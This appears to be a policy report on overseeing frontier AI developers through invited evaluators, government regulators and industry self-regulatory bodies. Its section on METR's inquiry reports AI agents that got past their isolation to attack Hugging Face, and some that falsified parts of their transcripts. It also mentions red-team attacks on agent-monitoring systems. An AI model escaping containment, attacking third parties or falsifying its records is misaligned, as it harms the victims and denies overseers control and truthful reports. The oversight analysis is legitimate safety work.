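Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI's programme comes from three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The three may bear a grudge over their dismissal, but they also saw the negotiations from inside.

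OpenAI told NPR in a statement that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

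The lack of a standard explains why the terms vary, but not why OpenAI chose narrow ones. A month earlier Anthropic, which has similar competitors and secrets, had given METR broader access and clearer publication rights. Still, Anthropic has done this for one organisation, while OpenAI has given access to four. An assessor with a narrow assignment may also study its subject more closely than a team assessing the whole company.

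### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The most fully documented example of the voluntary form is an inquiry that predates both programmes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the barriers meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then investigated the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms, methods and gaps.

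The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and published their report four weeks later. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents attacked, but it can't reliably show how many others refused or did something else. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board where they coordinated. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

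METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, or some $67,000 for each day on site. Most of that usage was AI agents reading the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years.

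The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for this analysis. OpenAI switched off filters that had been blocking the work and raised the limit on how fast the team could use the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. But agents running on Sol had also taken part in the incident and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. If Sol were inclined to excuse its own copies, the team would have had difficulty detecting that with this method. Wijk and colleagues instead report that their AI analysts were unreliable. The analysts had much worse judgement than human researchers, and an automated search for agents that had falsified parts of their transcripts missed several cases. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

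The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not change the instructions or the task to see whether the model still attacked, which would have been the most direct way to find out what had caused the behaviour. A small share of the agents' messages and actions was also missing from the data.

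Other gaps came from the agreement. OpenAI chose the period under review, which ended on 13 July and so left out a later intrusion by the agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one requested by OpenAI about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. A government deciding whether OpenAI could safely continue would need most of this missing information.

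OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

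The investigators disclose in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Still, an investigator who depends on being invited back has a reason to soften a report, whether or not the company pays.

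### The case for voluntary evaluation

Supporters of invited evaluation can point to its speed. The EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, sent its first formal requests for information two days before the METR team published its findings. Those findings improved because OpenAI agreed to extra visits and broader data. An investigator with a court order may get less help from the engineers who know where the records are. An invited assessor can also study a model during training, before any release that would trigger a government test.

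AI companies have given outside evaluators considerably more access without being legally required to. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic using internal documents the company chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how several companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning in early 2026. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. By October of that year, six METR staff had desks at Anthropic.

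Few people can do this work, and voluntary agreements let them start immediately. METR lists two exercises, one at Anthropic (published in March) and one at OpenAI (published in October), in which one or two outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities both times. The companies had an obvious interest in fixing these, so nobody needed the power to make them do it.

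An invited evaluator can also publish criticism of a company and keep its access. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk through automated AI research, based partly on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It objected to the survey's size and framing and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR the broadest access of any evaluator. This is only one case, and the criticism concerned the quality of an argument and did not require Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

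### A finding binds nobody

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A CDT paper she co-wrote adds that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may overlook harms to civil rights.

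Bogen's objection is strongest when safety is expensive. A company will usually fix a flaw in its monitoring system because the fix is cheap and the flaw is embarrassing. But if an assessor concludes that a new model is too dangerous to release, the accord leaves the final decision to the company, which has to weigh the assessor's opinion against perhaps billions of dollars in revenue and the risk that a rival will release first.

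Publishing an assessment can put some pressure on a company to act on it. Customers, insurers and legislators can respond to a public warning, and directors who ignored one would find it hard to defend themselves after an accident. But this works only if the assessor can publish in time and readers can see enough of the evidence to believe the warning. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. A law could make assessments mandatory, but a contract can secure some of the same protections sooner.

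### A checklist of contract terms

The companies also have legitimate demands. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor that wants an employee's access should expect to accept an employee's security rules. A contract that protects both sides would include these terms:

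1. The assessor chooses its own staff. The company may reject a person only for a stated conflict of interest or security reason, and the assessor may publish the number of rejections.
2. The assessor can add questions during the work, and its report lists every question the company ruled out.
3. Assessors see what employees doing similar work see, including code, training records and internal messages. The contract lists the exceptions, and the company gives a written reason for any other refusal.
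4. The assessor designs the searches that select records for review, or draws a random sample, so that the company does not choose the evidence.
5. Any employee may speak to the assessor privately, and the company promises not to punish anyone for doing so. METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews.
6. If the company supplies the AI tools, the assessor checks a random sample of their output by hand or with another developer's model. An openly available model running on the company's own computers would allow this without sending secrets to a competitor.
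7. The company preserves the models and logs involved in an incident and lets the assessor run experiments on them under secure conditions.
8. The assessor publishes by a fixed date. The company may redact only from a closed list of categories, the assessor may describe and dispute each redaction, and a person whom both sides accepted in advance settles disagreements within two weeks.
9. The board committee receives the unredacted report. The company answers each finding publicly within 30 days, saying what it will change and by when.
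10. For a few severe findings, which the contract defines beforehand, the company agrees to suspend the model or activity until the assessor confirms a repair.
11. The company cannot end the contract during an open inquiry except for a serious breach, such as a leak. If either side leaves early, the assessor may say so and explain why.
12. The assessor tests and audits its own security at least once a year, a practice that METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes, and regularly reviews who has access to company information. Any ban on working for competitors applies to individuals for a short period and not to the whole organisation, because otherwise each company could take a scarce evaluator off the market.

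The agreement to suspend a model is the hardest of these to obtain and the most valuable, because it gives the assessor's findings some practical effect. But the company and the assessor could agree to waive it, and nobody else would have standing to object unless the contract gave a third party, such as a government agency, the right to enforce it.

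## Government regulators and state testing institutes

The simplest reason for putting oversight of AI in public hands is that the law can give a government agency the right to examine a model without a contract. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the period under review, and METR could not search the company's systems. A government inspector with the right powers could have demanded the missing records, and OpenAI would have faced a penalty for withholding them.

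A public body also has duties to everyone a model might harm, including people who never use it. A public regulator doesn't have to win clients, and although developers can lobby against it, they can't hire a different one. A private evaluator that writes harsh reports may lose clients to a gentler one, a risk that Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls "evaluator shopping."

Public bodies already test and regulate other dangerous products. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. It examines the evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of faults and injuries, and can order a recall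 or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) scored six ways of governing AI on criteria from political theory and rated the FDA "strong" on accountability because of these powers.

That rating is one researcher's judgement, and it covers fairly simple systems. Three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and the FDA had not authorised any that use generative AI. A frontier model is much harder to assess, and may be more capable than the people testing it.

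No developer can dismiss a public body, but a minister may be able to cut its budget, replace its head or withhold its findings. The case for a public body therefore depends on its powers and on how easily politicians can interfere with its work.

### Anthropic's proposal for an aviation-style regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and medicines, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if made badly. He proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Frontier models would have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

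Until then Anthropic had mainly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed costs and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has since proved that the risks are real.

Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, tell the government about critical incidents within 15 days, and hire a qualified outside evaluator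 to review their claims.

The power to block a model is less definite in the framework than in Amodei's essay. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes his plan as an agency that could block a release "immediately, from Day 1". The framework instead offers "a range of options" and allows legislators to start with something lighter. In the version it describes most fully, the agency could act if:

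- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

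Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency. It might have to sue the developer instead of issuing orders itself, though it could impose temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. Developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure. Under another option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk and would have to show that the evaluation was missing, rushed or done by the wrong people. If a developer and its evaluator both concluded that a model was safe, and government scientists then got it to produce working instructions for a pathogen, that finding would not be enough for the agency to act. The FAA, by contrast, can refuse to certify an aircraft because its own engineers are not satisfied, even though it leaves part of the checking to manufacturers such as Boeing.

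There is good reason for some limits on the agency. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the government issued its export-control directive against Anthropic two days after he published his essay. But legislators could guard against arbitrary orders by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and defend it in court, while still letting it use its own tests.

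Some critics suspect that the proposal serves Anthropic's interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Large developers already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while a smaller rival would have to hire them. Anthropic's financial thresholds would spare most start-ups, though a growing company would face the full cost as it began to compete with the leaders. Anthropic also asks for some terms that would be inconvenient for it. Developers that complied with the rules could still be sued, and states could keep their own laws unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework.

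OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that policymakers would have to build much of what the plan relies on, including the institutions that would do the assessing. Anthropic admits a similar gap in its own plan, since a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It says a government agency would ideally do this work itself eventually.

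### An international agency

Sam Altman has proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under treaties. According to Axios, the United States would lead a forum that certified countries, companies and safety standards, and members would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. A model released in one country may reach users in all the others, a problem that an international body could address but no national regulator can solve alone. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a reactor, but they would find AI models harder to track because a company or a thief can copy them onto ordinary storage devices. Governments outside the American alliance may also object to a certifier that Washington leads. Google has suggested a looser system, described in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), in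 which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. This system would not need a world agency, but every country would have to trust the others' testers.

### Three existing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute, the American centre now called CAISI and the EU's AI Office do different jobs, although people often group them together. The British and American bodies began as testing institutes with no power to regulate, while the AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act.

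The British and American governments have changed their institutes without passing new statutes. British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its focus towards crime and national security and away from questions such as bias. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office's main duties are harder to change because they come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and national governments would have to amend.

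The Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then evaluate the model and appoint panel members to help. It doesn't have to act on an alert, and could decide to wait if it were worried about a quarrel with Washington. If something then went wrong, there would be a written record that its own experts had warned it.

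| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Tests frontier models and advises government | Tests models, develops standards and assesses foreign systems | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| **Yearly budget** | About $80 million | $10 million | Comes from the European Commission |
| **Staff** | Researchers and civil servants | A very small staff with an acting director | Commission staff, with advice from the scientific panel |
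| **Legal powers over developers** | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines, acting for the Commission |
| **Publications** | Test results, where its agreements allow | Stopped publishing its research in 2026 | Guidance for developers and a code of practice |
| **Political control** | A government minister | The Commerce Department and, reportedly, a White House office | The European Commissioners |

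Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. If each institute spent its whole budget on engineers' pay, the American centre, CAISI, could employ ten and its British counterpart eighty. The British number is based on the Associated Press estimate that CAISI has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Some people will work at public institutes for less because the work matters to them, but the institutes have to compete with developers for the rest.

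State testers have produced useful results with modest powers. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. Both teams got past the model's built-in safeguards with publicly known techniques. The model had been on sale for about a month when the institutes published their results, and neither institute could have ordered Anthropic to withhold it.

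The British institute has more money than its American counterpart but little power. The EU has the power, but few of the leading developers are based there. Most are in the United States, which has the smallest institute.

### What happened to the American centre

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of starting. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

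In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which justifies secrecy and leaves less room for concerns such as privacy and civil rights.

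The new reporting line probably did not cause the centre to stop publishing, because the centre had stopped by August, apparently before the new line began. The loss of two directors in a few months may have contributed, or officials in the Commerce Department may have decided that the results were too sensitive to publish. Nobody outside the government can tell which, and Congress would need to know, because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

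There is also a case for moving the centre closer to the president. Supporters think this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. A small office several levels down in the Commerce Department can find a dangerous flaw but fail to interest anyone who could act on it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says the president's Super Intelligence Force reports directly to him and his chief of staff. A warning that reached the force's leaders could therefore get a quick response. One of those leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies.

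This argument would be more persuasive if the centre were still publishing. When its advice is private, Congress and the public cannot check whether the White House followed it or whether it was good. Some secrecy is still reasonable, since a president's adviser may need to speak privately and some test results would help attackers. The British institute also works inside a government department. The main difference between useful access and political control is whether scientists can put their findings on record before officials decide how to respond.

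The centre's role is unclear for another reason. The administration has asked companies to test themselves and hire outside auditors, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is then for. CAISI could check the auditors' work by repeating some of their tests, but that would take more staff than it has, particularly for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, points out that testers used to look only at whether an agent had completed its task, such as booking the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. They now have to examine every step.

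### Improvised control in the summer of 2026

The US had no regulator, but in June the president ordered a voluntary system in which government testers examine models before release. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but wanted testing to be compulsory. Under a voluntary system, a developer can decline a test or release its model before the testers have finished. The order also gave a weak institute more work.

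The directive against Fable 5, a model already on sale, came the same month. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Thomas reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The administration still publicly opposed anything like an FDA for AI, but officials told Axios privately that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

These episodes show that the government already exercised unpredictable control over AI developers, which weakens the argument that a regulator would bring government control to an industry otherwise free of it. Anthropic and OpenAI could not look up the limit their models had supposedly crossed, and other companies learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. The episodes also make the June order look less voluntary, since a company that refuses a test knows what the government can do to it.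 A statute with a published limit, a time limit on emergency orders and a right of appeal would give developers more protection than they had that summer.

The best argument for the improvised approach is its speed. Officials who believed a model posed a serious danger acted within days, while a formal regulator might have spent weeks gathering evidence. A provisional order like the one in the FRONTIER Act would preserve much of that speed.

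### Trump v. Slaughter

Tucker would give the heads of an independent agency job security, so that they can refuse a politician's demands without being dismissed. Congress used to provide this by creating commissions whose members the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) rules out that protection for almost any agency that could regulate AI.

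The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC. By law he could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners because the Court did not then regard their work as executive.

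On 29 June 2026 six of the nine justices decided against her and overruled the 1935 decision. They held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court for penalties and other remedies. An AI regulator that wrote safety rules, halted releases or fined developers would exercise similar powers, so the president could dismiss its head at will, even the day before a popular model's release.

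Chief Justice Roberts defended presidential control of agencies as a matter of democratic responsibility. If voters know that the president controls an agency, they know whom to blame for its mistakes. He also wrote that freeing officials from presidential oversight "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance", because such officials often become more dependent on Congress.

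The argument is right that removal protection does not take politics out of an agency, since Congress can still threaten its budget and question its leaders. But it does not help with credible commitment. A developer that has a president's sympathy now has less reason to believe that the president's regulator will refuse it. The president would have to dismiss the official openly and accept the blame if the model then caused harm. That may deter him in a prominent case, but it will do less to deter him from pressuring the official in a private phone call.

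The three dissenting justices objected that the decision upsets a practice dating from 1887 and that the Constitution has no provision for removing such officials. They also asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only ones exempt from the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Court's ruling in *Slaughter* left open the position of the Federal Reserve, which the Court decided the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. By five votes to four, the justices upheld the rule that a president needs cause to remove the Reserve's governors, and required him to give them notice and a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. The First and Second Banks of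 the United States, founded in the early republic, had also influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. An AI regulator has no such precedent. Congress probably couldn't solve this problem by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI either, because the justices left open how much executive power the Reserve may hold while its governors keep their protection, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

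*Slaughter* does leave some room for independence. The justices distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress to legislate, and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Congress could therefore try to create a testing institute that worked for it, measured models and reported the results. Its director might have a fixed term that the president could not cut short. The institute could not halt a model or fine anyone. It is less certain whether it could force a developer to provide access, because the Court described the FTC's investigations of companies alongside its powers to enforce the law. If the institute could not compel access, Congress could let an executive agency do so and require that agency to share the results with the institute.

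### What a legislature can still protect

Drafters of US legislation should assume that the president will control any agency with power over AI developers, even if the statute says otherwise. When courts have struck down limits on the president's power to fire an agency's leaders, they have usually left the rest of the law in force. If Congress grants an agency broad powers only because it will be independent, the president could therefore end up controlling those powers. Taking them back would require a new law, which, as Justice Gorsuch observed, the president would probably veto. Congress could reduce this risk by writing into the original statute that specified powers lapse if a court strikes down the limits on firing.

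Money is easier to secure. Congress could fund the agency from an industry fee fixed by statute, instead of voting on its budget every year. It could also exempt technical staff from the standard federal pay scale. Thomas agrees that Congress could in theory give a direct regulator these advantages, but he doubts that it would, because it has never written a statute that lets civil servants earn $1 million. He may be right that Congress won't allow salaries that high, but the agency could do much better than CAISSI without matching the companies' best offers.

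A duty to publish would directly address the failure at CAISSI. The statute could require the agency to publish its results within 30 days of a model's release, withholding only kinds of information listed in the statute, and to give selected members of Congress the full version. A president could still appoint a director who disliked publishing, but that director would be breaking the law by withholding results, and everyone could see that a report was late. Scientists should also be able to attach a signed dissent to a report if their managers change a conclusion.

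Voting rules offer weaker protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. If the law divides the seats between the parties, a large enough majority would need at least one vote from outside the president's party. But these rules make it harder for an agency to do anything. A president who wanted no regulation could dismiss enough members to leave the commission with too few to act. Requiring four votes out of five to stop a dangerous model would also favour releasing it. Congress could avoid that by writing a limit into the statute and barring the release of any model that crosses it unless four members vote to allow it.

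Senate approval would give legislators some influence over who leads the agency, though an acting director can run it for a time while the post is vacant. Job protections for technical staff below the agency's leadership are less secure than they used to be. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether a president may directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants.

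None of this binds other countries. The British Parliament could establish the AI Security Institute in law, guarantee its access to models and protect its director from being dismissed for an unwelcome finding. Thomas concludes that an independent body in the United States now has to be private, with a board the president cannot dismiss.

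## An industry body supervised by government

Congress can also give binding authority to a private organisation, provided a government agency supervises it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes and enforces rules for the companies that belong to it. Congress has used SROs for brokers, futures traders, the electricity grid and horse racing. An SRO for AI could pay engineers what AI developers pay and draw on the developers' knowledge. But the developers would also have a large say in rules that cost them money.

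### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most proposals for AI copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a private nonprofit that lives on its members' fees. It also licenses individual brokers and watches the markets for insider trading, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its authority over a brokerage works as follows:

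1. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public must join, so expulsion ends that business.
2. Members pay for FINRA, which therefore doesn't need an annual vote in Congress.
3. FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and the SEC publishes it for comment. Apart from some minor changes, the rule takes effect only when the SEC approves it. It then binds every member.
4. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and investigate complaints.
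5. When they find a violation, the firm usually settles. If it contests the charge, a hearing panel decides, and can fine, suspend or expel the firm or bar an individual from the industry.
6. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In an AI version, a developer would have to join the SRO before releasing a frontier model in the United States. The SRO might write a rule requiring developers to test how much their models help amateurs make biological weapons. The supervising agency would approve the rule, and the SRO's examiners would check that each developer had run the test properly. A developer that left the SRO could not keep selling its models, whereas it can withdraw from the White House Accord without penalty.

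### The Hassabis, Google and Treasury proposals

Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June 2026 and called its version a FARO. The idea drew much more attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan. (He stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).)

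In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source developers on its board. The body would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores instead of the computation used to train them, so a small but capable model could qualify. A developer that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to make its model score badly, though Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of the "frontier" label.

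Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, deception, and attempts to bypass safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass before release in the American market. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

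Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a similar plan, under which a new regulator would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, the plan would let Wall Street and the AI industry set safety standards jointly. Banks wanted protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted something more predictable than that summer's restrictions. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July, and the president had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do.

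*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now leads a safety nonprofit, wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis does not say when the system would become compulsory or who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the member companies had a say in that decision, they could keep the system voluntary for years.

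### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas, who proposed an AI SRO in April, has since described its institutions in more detail. Under his plan, membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations. The supervising agency would control that threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Members would otherwise be tempted to set the membership rule in their own favor, since it determines who pays and votes. Thomas would build the agency out of CAISI's model-testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department, because the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological tests.

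Member companies would elect the industry governors, so that no single company owned a seat. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the agency could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants people with judgement and experience of adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than the Turing Award winners Hassabis has in mind.

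An SRO has an incentive to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's proposal was inadequate. This combines the powers of two existing agencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard, though Thomas says it cannot punish a poor response, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. If the agency asked for a rule on AI agents escaping from test environments, the developers would have a strong reason to draft a serious one, because otherwise officials who knew less about their systems would write it.

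Enforcement staff would audit training, testing and post-release monitoring. A model would have to pass safety evaluations even if the developer meant to use it only internally. The staff who wrote the tests would work separately from those who enforced them. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the agency would concentrate on large fines and suspending models already in use. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement against one another, because each rule costs some companies more than others. Developers might also use enforcement to harass a rival, so examiners would need to choose their own targets.

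Thomas would pay engineers about $1 million a year each, funded by a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. If those sales came to, say, $300 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, enough to pay 300 such engineers. Spreading the cost over every user of computing would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer than membership fees would. Google would still collect part of the money, though, because it sells computing as well as developing models. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate, partly so that nobody could underfund the SRO.

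### How few votes would tip the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas. If all 22 vote, the public governors can pass a strict rule by 12 to 10. One defection ties the vote at 11, and the rule fails if a tie defeats a motion. With two defections, the industry governors can pass their own rule.

On a board with *P* public and *I* industry governors, industry can block a rule if at least (*P* − *I*)/2 public governors vote with it, and pass one if more than (*P* − *I*)/2 do. A margin of three seats, as on a board of 13 and 10, is noticeably safer than a margin of two, because blocking a rule takes two defectors instead of one. On a board of 16 and 6, it would take five.

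Independent governors could side with the industry without being corrupt. FINRA treats governors as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member firm, but a person can pass that test and still share the industry's outlook or hope to work in it later. Thomas's appointment rule adds to the problem because six of ten industry governors could block any candidate they expected to be strict. He accepts this because he wants independent governors whom the industry respects. A statute could limit the damage by letting an outside committee fill any seat that stayed empty for 90 days.

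### Why the supervisor must approve the rules

The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from letting private parties govern others without government control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

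SRO rules therefore need the agency's approval before they take effect. Some judges have required the agency to have more than the power to reject rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court found the horse-racing SRO unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission could not rewrite its rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

The doctrine also affects penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business before any public official had considered the decision. A ban on releasing a frontier model could do similar damage to a developer. An AI SRO's refusal might therefore not take effect until the agency had reviewed it, so the statute should keep the model off the market during the review.

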